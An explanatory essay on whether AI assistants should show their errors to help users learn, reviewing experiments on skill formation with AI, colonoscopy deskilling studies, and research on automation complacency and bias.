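# Should AI systems expose their errors so that users can learn the underlying skill?

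## What does it mean for an AI system to expose its errors?

An AI system exposes its errors when it shows users where it went wrong, where its answer is doubtful, or what steps it took to reach that answer. AI assistants such as ChatGPT write computer code and answer medical questions for people who could do part of that work themselves or would like to learn it. When an assistant catches its own mistake, its designers can have it show the mistake to the user or silently correct it and present a clean answer. People recommend exposing errors for largely unrelated reasons: to stop users from trusting the assistant blindly, to help them learn the skill, or to make sure that somebody can still catch a faulty AI system when such systems do most of the work.

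A junior programmer asks an AI assistant for a short C program that goes through a grid of numbers row by row. C counts from zero, so the rows of a four-row grid are numbered 0 to 3, and a correct loop runs as long as the row number `i` satisfies `i < rows`. The assistant's code has `i <= rows`, which makes the loop run one step too far, onto a row 4 that does not exist. C does not stop the program there. The program goes on to use whatever lies next in memory, so it may crash, print a wrong result, or appear to work until somebody gives it a different grid. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes this example from an introductory course at the University of Auckland, where software deliberately put the error into students' code.

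### Five ways to show the mistake

With a general notice, the programmer sees the faulty code and, below it, a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes. ChatGPT has such a line. Microsoft 365 Copilot had one too, until Microsoft decided to hide it by default because it annoyed business customers, as Windows Latest reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot drops AI can make mistakes alert by default* (2025). A more informative notice would give an error rate, such as 5 in 100 programs of this kind failing their tests. Either notice reads the same below a correct program as below a faulty one, so it can help the programmer decide how much to test but not where to look. In *Hugging Chat*, a page of design advice about a chatbot with such a disclaimer, Microsoft says the disclaimer could reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them on a product's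 actual users.

A flag of doubt applies to one particular answer. The assistant might highlight a loop and say that its upper limit may be off, or attach a confidence of 60 per cent to the whole program. This gives the programmer a place to start, which is a good part of the work of debugging. The flags are useful only if they mark the lines that are actually faulty. A flag on a correct line wastes time, and a faulty line without a flag may be worse than no flags at all, since the programmer tends to assume that unflagged lines are correct. OpenAI asks its models for something similar in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how they should behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the spec's account of honesty as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

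If the assistant shows its reasoning, the programmer can read the steps above the code. One step might be "go through the rows from 0 up to and including `rows`." A programmer who remembers that array indexes in C start at zero can catch the error there, perhaps more easily than in the code, but a beginner who has never understood this will accept the step. The steps can also be correct when the code is wrong. "Handle each row once" is a good plan, but reading it may reassure the programmer about a loop that does something else.

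In the fourth design, the assistant shows natural errors (mistakes it made unintentionally) that it has caught itself, for instance because a test run failed. It crosses out the wrong line and leaves it on the screen beside the corrected one, with an explanation that row numbers end at `rows - 1`, rather than replacing the line without comment. The programmer gets a working program and a small lesson, but has no error left to find. The design also doesn't help with errors that the assistant never catches.

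A planted error is one that designers or teachers put into the output on purpose. Here the assistant's code was correct until the software changed `<` to `<=`, and the programmer, who has been told that something may be wrong, has to find the error. A similar classroom exercise is the erroneous example, a worked solution containing a mistake that learners have to find, explain or correct. Planting a single known error, or marking the student's repair of it, requires a correct version to start from, so the assistant must be good enough to produce one. The Auckland software therefore altered only code that had already passed its tests.

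Planting an error is also the only one of these designs that makes the answer worse than it had to be, since the others deal with mistakes that occur anyway. The designs also leave very different amounts of checking to the user. A check here is a person's own attempt to test an answer against the evidence, whether or not it succeeds. A general notice leaves the whole check to the programmer, who may well skip it. A planted error makes the check hard to skip, while a marked correction leaves the programmer with no check to do.

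### The rival: just give the best answer

An assistant built only for answer quality would test the program before showing it, fix the faulty line without mentioning it, and hand over working code. One argument for this is that the programmer asked for a program. The people who will depend on it gain nothing from an instructive bug, and studying struck-out lines takes time from the programmer's other work. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, allows for this: someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and reliance is acceptable where the person would endorse it on reflection. Respect for the user also supports this approach. The revised Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" as a step towards paternalism. An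 assistant that withholds a good answer for the user's own improvement, without asking, fits that description fairly well. An assistant can also aim for answer quality without concealing errors. Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, because the user probably wants the whole program to work.

The case for exposing errors is that the exchange produces more than a program. *The generative paradox* (2026), a paper on AI and human capability, distinguishes the joint product from a second outcome, which is what people can understand, challenge, repair and reproduce once the assistance changes or disappears. The junior programmer will some day have to review code written by other people and by the assistant, and it is hard to see how they would get practice if every program arrives in working order. Pădurean and colleagues ask what incentive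 students have to inspect code closely when it always seems to work. A visible mistake gives them a reason to look. AI companies say they care about this second outcome too. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI lists human agency among its core values, which Newsroom America paraphrases as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Even an assistant that writes good loops does poorly by that standard if its users cannot tell a good loop from a bad one.

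Some of this disagreement is about goals, which experiments can't settle. A programmer who wants to learn and one who just wants to finish the work can reasonably expect different things from the same assistant, and Anthropic makes an exception for people who have expressed a desire to improve. *The generative paradox* argues that delegation is harmless in itself but becomes a problem when AI output replaces the constructing, evaluating or revising through which a person was supposed to develop or maintain a capability. Whether that happens in a given case, and whether a visible mistake prevents it, are empirical questions. If people learn nothing from seeing errors, most of the case for exposing them disappears, even for the users most eager to learn.

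### Performance with the assistant, and without it

To find out whether users learn a skill, researchers have to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the assistant. From here on, "skill" means unaided performance. Performance with the assistant, the quality of what the person and the system produce together, is easier to measure, but it can be high whether the user learned a great deal or nothing. If the assistant writes a correct loop, the joint result is correct whether the programmer studied every line or ignored the code.

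Psychologists knew well before chatbots that people can perform well without learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and cannot apply the material later. They define performance as what one observes during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that a person can carry to other tasks independently. They complain that research on generative AI blurs the two, citing a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine "student learning" and then reported academic performance.

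Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, turns the distinction into two quantities. Trattner's subject is fact-checking, but the scheme carries over to programming without much strain. The "tool-removal cost" compares how people do with the assistant and without it, right now. The "epistemic transfer effect" compares how people do later, after different kinds of practice:

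ETE = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here Y(c) is the score a person would get on a later test after practice c, such as a month of programming with the assistant. Y(k) is the score the same person would get after a comparison activity k, and E is the average over people and test items. People must take the test without the assistant or any equivalent AI tool. The items must be new, because otherwise the test may only measure memory of old answers. Some time must also pass before the test, so that a brief after-effect isn't mistaken for lasting change.

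The measured effect of practising with an AI assistant depends on the comparison, as a made-up example shows. Suppose programmers who have practised with an assistant solve 90 per cent of problems with it and 60 per cent without it. The 30-point drop shows that the assistant is useful, but not that anyone has lost a skill, since the same programmers may have started at 50 or 70 per cent. Now suppose they score 60 per cent again on new problems a month later, while a second group that practised without AI scores 70 and a third group that did something unrelated scores 55. Practice with the assistant was then worth 5 points more than no practice and 10 points less than practice without AI. These results could be reported as "AI helps people learn" or "AI harms learning", but both claims omit the comparison group.

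Another reason to insist on unaided performance is that judging the two designs with the assistant switched on would settle the comparison before the study began. Planted errors necessarily lower the quality of the assistant's output, while a design built for answer quality raises it. Trattner also points to older research on learning in which practice that felt harder at the time led to better performance later, so assisted and unaided performance can even move in opposite directions.

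### What can go wrong with skill and with attention

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a programmer who used to trace loops by hand leaves them to the assistant for two years and then can no longer do it. Beginners may fail to acquire a skill at all, because the assistant does the part of the work that would have taught it. A junior programmer might deliver working loops for a year without learning why they stop at `rows - 1`. Medical writers call this "never-skilling", the term used in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. *AI In Dental Education* applies that term to trainees and "deskilling" to experienced clinicians. Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling, because a beginner has no earlier score for comparison. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, deskilling shows up as decline on assessments that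 once demonstrated competence.

Both the clinical and the dental paper add a third danger, "mis-skilling", in which people learn faulty reasoning from faulty AI output. Any scheme for exposing errors must account for this, because a student who never finds the planted `<=` may conclude that loops should be written that way.

Other terms describe how people treat a system's output while using it. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its reliability warrants, as when the programmer stops running tests even though one program in twenty still fails. Automation bias is giving the output more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, the programmer counts four rows in the grid, the assistant's program reports five, and the programmer assumes the count of four was wrong. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't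 flag it, as when the programmer skips the faulty loop because the assistant highlighted only other lines. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the programmer accepts the assistant's suggestion to change a correct `<` to `<=`.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats complacency and bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. A person can still show one without the other. A programmer who tests every line is hardly complacent, but may still trust the assistant's code over the test results whenever the code fails.

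### Three benefits that people run together

Advocates of exposing errors tend to promise several benefits at once. One is that users will rely on the system to the right degree, which means accepting its answers when they are right, rejecting them when they are wrong, and checking about as much as the error rate warrants. This is the stated aim of Microsoft's advice on disclaimers, which rightly contains no promise about learning. A programmer who reads that 5 programs in 100 fail may do the right amount of testing without learning anything about loops.

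Learning the task is a separate benefit, measured by how well the user performs without the assistant. Learning does not guarantee sensible reliance either. A busy student who has mastered loops can still accept the assistant's code without checking it.

Oversight capacity is people's ability to notice when an AI system is wrong, work out why, and act on it. Skill at the task surely helps, since it is hard to say what is wrong with a loop one could not have written. But skill may not be enough when the assistant writes ten thousand lines of code overnight, or when the person who spots the fault has no authority to delay the release. General knowledge about AI is not enough either. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes understanding what AI systems are and how they behave from being able to evaluate a specific output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own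 reasoning, and a dentist could easily have the first without the second.

Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. Trattner makes this point about trust, reliance and the quality of joint decisions, none of which shows by itself how well a person will later handle a new case alone. If a class finds nine out of ten planted loop errors, the students can evidently find such errors when they have reason to expect them. But they may have become so suspicious that they also reject correct code, which only a test with both right and wrong answers would reveal. Finding out whether they write better loops on their own requires a later test with the assistant switched off. To learn whether they could oversee the assistant at work, one would have to switch it back on, give them natural errors without warning, and watch what they do.

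## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work?

Beginners learn less from a task when an AI assistant does it for them, at least over the hour or so that researchers have observed. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. It comes mostly from one study of Polish doctors, and studies of doctors in Norway and Japan have not found the same loss. All of these researchers measured how people performed without AI, but they made very different comparisons.

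### Learning an unfamiliar library

The clearest experiment on beginners is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, so they were new to Trio but not to programming.

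Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had no assistant, but both groups had the instructions and could search the web. Everyone got up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of them a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Immediately afterwards, they took a 14-question quiz on the Trio library without AI. It tested whether they could find bugs, read code and understand the library's main concepts.

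The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is 0.738 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than roughly three-quarters of the other group.

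The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second program and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. This is a problem if programmers are expected to check AI-written code, because debugging is the skill they would need most. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it deserves less weight than the overall score.

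Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the result shows a failure to gain a skill, not the loss of one. The AI group did learn something, but less than the other group. It is hard to say how much less, because no third group took the quiz without doing the tasks. The quiz also came within minutes, whereas Trattner's definition of a lasting effect requires a delay. Programmers who went on using Trio for a month might close the gap, or they might keep delegating and widen it. The participants earned a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio, which probably made delegation more tempting. Still, Bastani and colleagues found a similar shortfall among school pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot, so the result is not limited to programmers.

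Getting people to work without AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used it anyway. After Shen and Tamkin issued stricter warnings, about a quarter still used it. For the main experiment, they moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### The people who learned with the assistant

Having AI did not condemn anyone to a low score. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group by what people did with the assistant:

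| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the code written, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
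| Kept asking the assistant to find or confirm fixes | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the people without AI, and took no longer. The slowest group learned the least. Shen and Tamkin also compared people who pasted the assistant's code with people who typed it out by hand, and found no notable difference in quiz scores, so typing, though slower, evidently doesn't require much thought.

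Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the table can't show whether asking for explanations helped them learn. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming in another library can ask a good conceptual question about Trio. Someone who is lost will paste in one error message after another, and would probably have done badly on the quiz with or without AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent average comes from only two people. Anthropic says this part of the study does not establish a causal link, which would require researchers to assign people at random to the different ways of working.

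### Learning from one's own errors

The programmers without AI made more errors as they worked, with a median of three against one in the AI group. Ten of the 12 people who finished both programs without an error had the assistant. Many of the errors were typos in variable or function names, which people fixed quickly, but others involved Trio itself. For example, Python gives a warning when a program creates a coroutine (a function that can pause and resume) but never uses the keyword `await` to run it. To resolve that warning, a programmer has to work out how Trio handles coroutines, which the quiz covered.

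Shen and Tamkin infer that much of what the no-AI group learned, especially about debugging, came from running into such errors and fixing them alone. Anthropic calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible, because the seven people who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors, fixed them on their own, and did well. But the experiment controlled access to the assistant, not the number of errors. The people without AI also spent more time actively writing code, which could explain their scores just as well.

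If this is right, it supports half of the case for exposing AI errors, that a flawless assistant deprives learners of something useful. It doesn't yet support the other half, that seeing the assistant's errors would help them learn. These programmers learned from their own mistakes, in code they had written and were trying to get running. A mistake in the assistant's code may not teach them as much.

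### Gains that ended with access to the tool

Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group ran a larger experiment with 480 of the firm's consultants (BCG, 2024). The consultants attempted short data science tasks outside their usual skills, such as writing Python code to merge and clean datasets. Those with ChatGPT did better than those without. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, however, ChatGPT worked as an "exoskeleton", and the consultants' new abilities did not persist once they lost access to it. Shen and Tamkin also describe a similar result by Wu and colleagues for everyday writing tasks such as performance reviews, where AI improved the immediate work but not what people later wrote alone.

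These experiments also concern skills that people never acquired. Using AI brought participants little or no lasting benefit, which is less serious than harm. A consultant who cleans a dataset with ChatGPT and can't do it alone the following week is no worse off than before, unless their employer now assumes they can.

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to have measured it before those people used AI. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news headlines with images were real or fake. People were 21 per cent more accurate when they discussed the items with a chatbot, according to MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. When they judged alone in week 4, they did worse than they had in week 0.

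Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. Their study had no comparison group that judged the news for four weeks without a chatbot, which weakens the conclusion considerably. Boredom by the fourth week or harder items later in the study could have lowered people's scores even if they had never used a chatbot.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

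The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

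Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that turned the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

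Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and the trial randomised only which days had AI once the system was in place, so anything else that changed between the periods could have moved the detection rate. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of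 clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could have caused the drop even if AI played no part. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also suspects that the patients differed in ways the adjustment missed.

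Budzyń and colleagues respond to some of this in their paper. The later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised the detection rate. But they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

The paper's supplementary analysis makes it harder to believe that the doctors simply lost skill. In the second period, doctors at the same centres did 734 colonoscopies with AI and found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance, but AI should have raised the rate. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a randomised study of US veterans' hospitals in which detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at sites that received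 the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at sites that did not. Perhaps the Polish rate did not rise with AI because the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these figures instead reflect a drop in the doctors' own detection so large that the AI recovered only part of it. On this view, earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose detection had already declined from using it. That can't explain the result from the veterans' hospitals, where the comparison doctors worked at sites without the devices, but it could still be true of the Polish centres.

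Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Deskilling comes from lack of practice, and these doctors kept practising. They did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's box on the screen might also look less actively on days without AI. That would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill, and a doctor could presumably correct it faster.

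In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable account, in which doctors stop practising the part that a tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. Doctors did find about the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most, per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), but these growths are too rare for this to be very reassuring. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters that their study was "designed to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions", and called for rigorous trials.

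### Doctors who did not get worse

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such a trial so far. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

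The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, the group ended about where it had started (odds ratio 1.03). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

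This study has its own weakness, which is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with practice, and their first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average. They might have improved more without AI, or AI might have weakened their skills and ordinary practice then made up the loss.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the last measurement, so the loss might fade once the AI is gone. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, give some reason to doubt this. Half of the endoscopy rooms at their hospital had AI, and 53 doctors worked both with and without it for three years, much as the Polish doctors did for three months. Their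 detection rate without AI did not decline. It rose among doctors who had started at 25 per cent or higher and stayed about the same among the others.

However, the study took place at a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of the colonoscopies without AI but in only 0.7 per cent of those with it. They suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team responds that the numbers are small (31 cancers against 16) and that cancers averaging 2 centimetres across are hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients probably differed to begin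 with. That may well be right, but if so, the matching of patients, on which the study relies, worked less well than one would hope.

One result even suggests that AI helps doctors in training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six new endoscopists, three trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the frequent alerts taught trainees to examine the bowel more thoroughly. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only three doctors with three others, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised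 suturing with AI guidance also kept their lead over a control group when they worked without it.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### How long researchers have followed people

Most studies of skills that people never gained are very short. Shen and Tamkin tested their programmers minutes after the task, and the consultants also did short tasks. Orzeszko and colleagues followed trainees for much longer, and their result conflicts with those of the short studies. Among the studies of lost skills, the one on judging news lasted four weeks, and the Polish colonoscopy study covered the three months after the AI arrived. The two longest, which covered roughly a year for experienced Norwegian doctors and three years in Japan, found no loss.

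We can learn little about chat assistants from the colonoscopy studies, however. A polyp detector draws a box on the screen, and the doctor still has to steer the camera, inspect the bowel wall and decide what to remove. GPT-4o could write the whole program for Shen and Tamkin's participants, and coding agents now do far longer tasks with less human involvement. If skill depends on doing the work, people who delegate all of it risk losing more skill than people who get a hint while doing it. None of these studies has followed such people for even a year.

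## Does seeing automation fail make people check it more carefully?

If the Polish endoscopists missed adenomas because they were looking less actively, seeing the AI miss a few might have kept them alert. Experiments with simpler automation suggest that this can work. People who have seen a system fail check it more than people who have only heard that it might, but they mostly guard against the kind of failure they saw. With chatbots, another obstacle is that people often don't notice the errors.

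### Why people stop watching a reliable system

People who work with automation usually have other things to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who has to navigate and answer the radio gains little by watching an autopilot that is almost always right, and gains even less as the autopilot improves.

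Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how skipping checks could become a habit. Each correct recommendation raises a person's trust, so they check a little less. When the system is right, skipping a check does no harm, which makes the next one easier to skip. A failure should lower trust and make checks seem worthwhile again.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. This would make sense if people become complacent by skipping checks without consequence, since practice with a system that works gives them more chances to do so. Automation bias affects experts too. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots whose planes were icing up. The pilots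 made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with no aid, but did worse with an aid that was wrong, even though they could feel from the plane's motion that something didn't fit. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only reported where the ice was. A chat assistant that supplies a finished answer is more like the aid that made recommendations.

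The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training may not prevent it entirely, but Manzey's own group in Berlin found a kind that reduces it.

### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, put engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically until a part such as a valve broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check this against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after 10 seconds, so the clicks showed what each student had looked at. The students also had to write down a reading every minute and click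 on a symbol that appeared at random, tasks that competed for their attention.

On the first day, the students learned to find faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid, and Bahner and colleagues told all of them that it could fail and they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew about the misses. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. Bahner and colleagues analysed data from 23 students, after excluding one who had ignored the instructions.

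At the first missed alarm, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had seen misses in training. Those who had seen misses had been looking at more readings while the aid reported no problem (19.1 clicks a minute against 14.4). At the second missed alarm, the gap had almost closed, to 22.2 against 18.2 per cent, probably because the first group had now experienced a missed alarm too, and this made them more vigilant than the warning had.

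These percentages correspond to roughly eight people out of ten compared with two out of eleven. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but the true effect could easily be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that general warnings don't work well. The line below ChatGPT's answers and a teacher telling pupils that an AI tutor can be wrong both give about as much warning as the warned students got.

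The false diagnosis at the end fooled 74 per cent of the students, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had seen missed alarms watched for missing alarms, but they did not check diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. On average, both groups looked up about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The students who caught the false one had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who fell for it.

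The students had reason to trust the diagnoses, since every one in training had been correct. Bahner and colleagues think it desirable for people to distinguish a system's reliable functions from its unreliable ones. They conclude that training should include failures of every function. That is feasible for an aid with two main functions, but much harder for a chat assistant, which can get the limit of a loop wrong, misread the request, or call a library function that doesn't exist. A programmer who has seen only faulty loops may be no better prepared for the other errors.

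### False diagnoses, early and late

In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper included false diagnoses in the training instead of missed alarms. Participants who had seen the false diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis and would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the later experiment well.

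Reichenbach and colleagues then used the same simulation to find out how experience with an aid builds up. All 88 students in their experiment had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and all had instructions to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was false. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis:

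| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4 per cent of the students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. Everyone had the same instructions, so this is again an effect of experience beyond that of a warning.

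Reichenbach and colleagues were surprised that a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students easier to fool. Students also did not check noticeably less as the session went on. These results count against the idea that people grow more careless with each success, at least over two hours. Complacency may take longer to develop, or these students may have been unusually conscientious. Even those who had never seen a failure looked up 92 per cent of the relevant readings, far more than the students in the 2008 experiment.

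Students who had seen an early failure looked up 97.4 per cent, and they kept this up until the end. Their reported trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure, then recovered gradually over about 20 correct diagnoses. Judging by reported trust alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the failure's effect on their behaviour was wearing off.

People can look up a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 students who accepted the last false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Immediately afterwards, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Click counts therefore overstate how well people check, and a design that makes users open the evidence may not get them to use it.

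### When nobody notices the error

A missed fault in the simulator eventually drives the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a wrong answer from a chatbot may never become obvious. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

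In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short justification each time. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters little because Shaw and Nave arranged the errors themselves.

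People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with one got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident than people without one (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

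The failures in Berlin made students more careful, but these errors had no clear effect on people's confidence. This is probably because nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, and people have to find out about an error before it can make them more careful.

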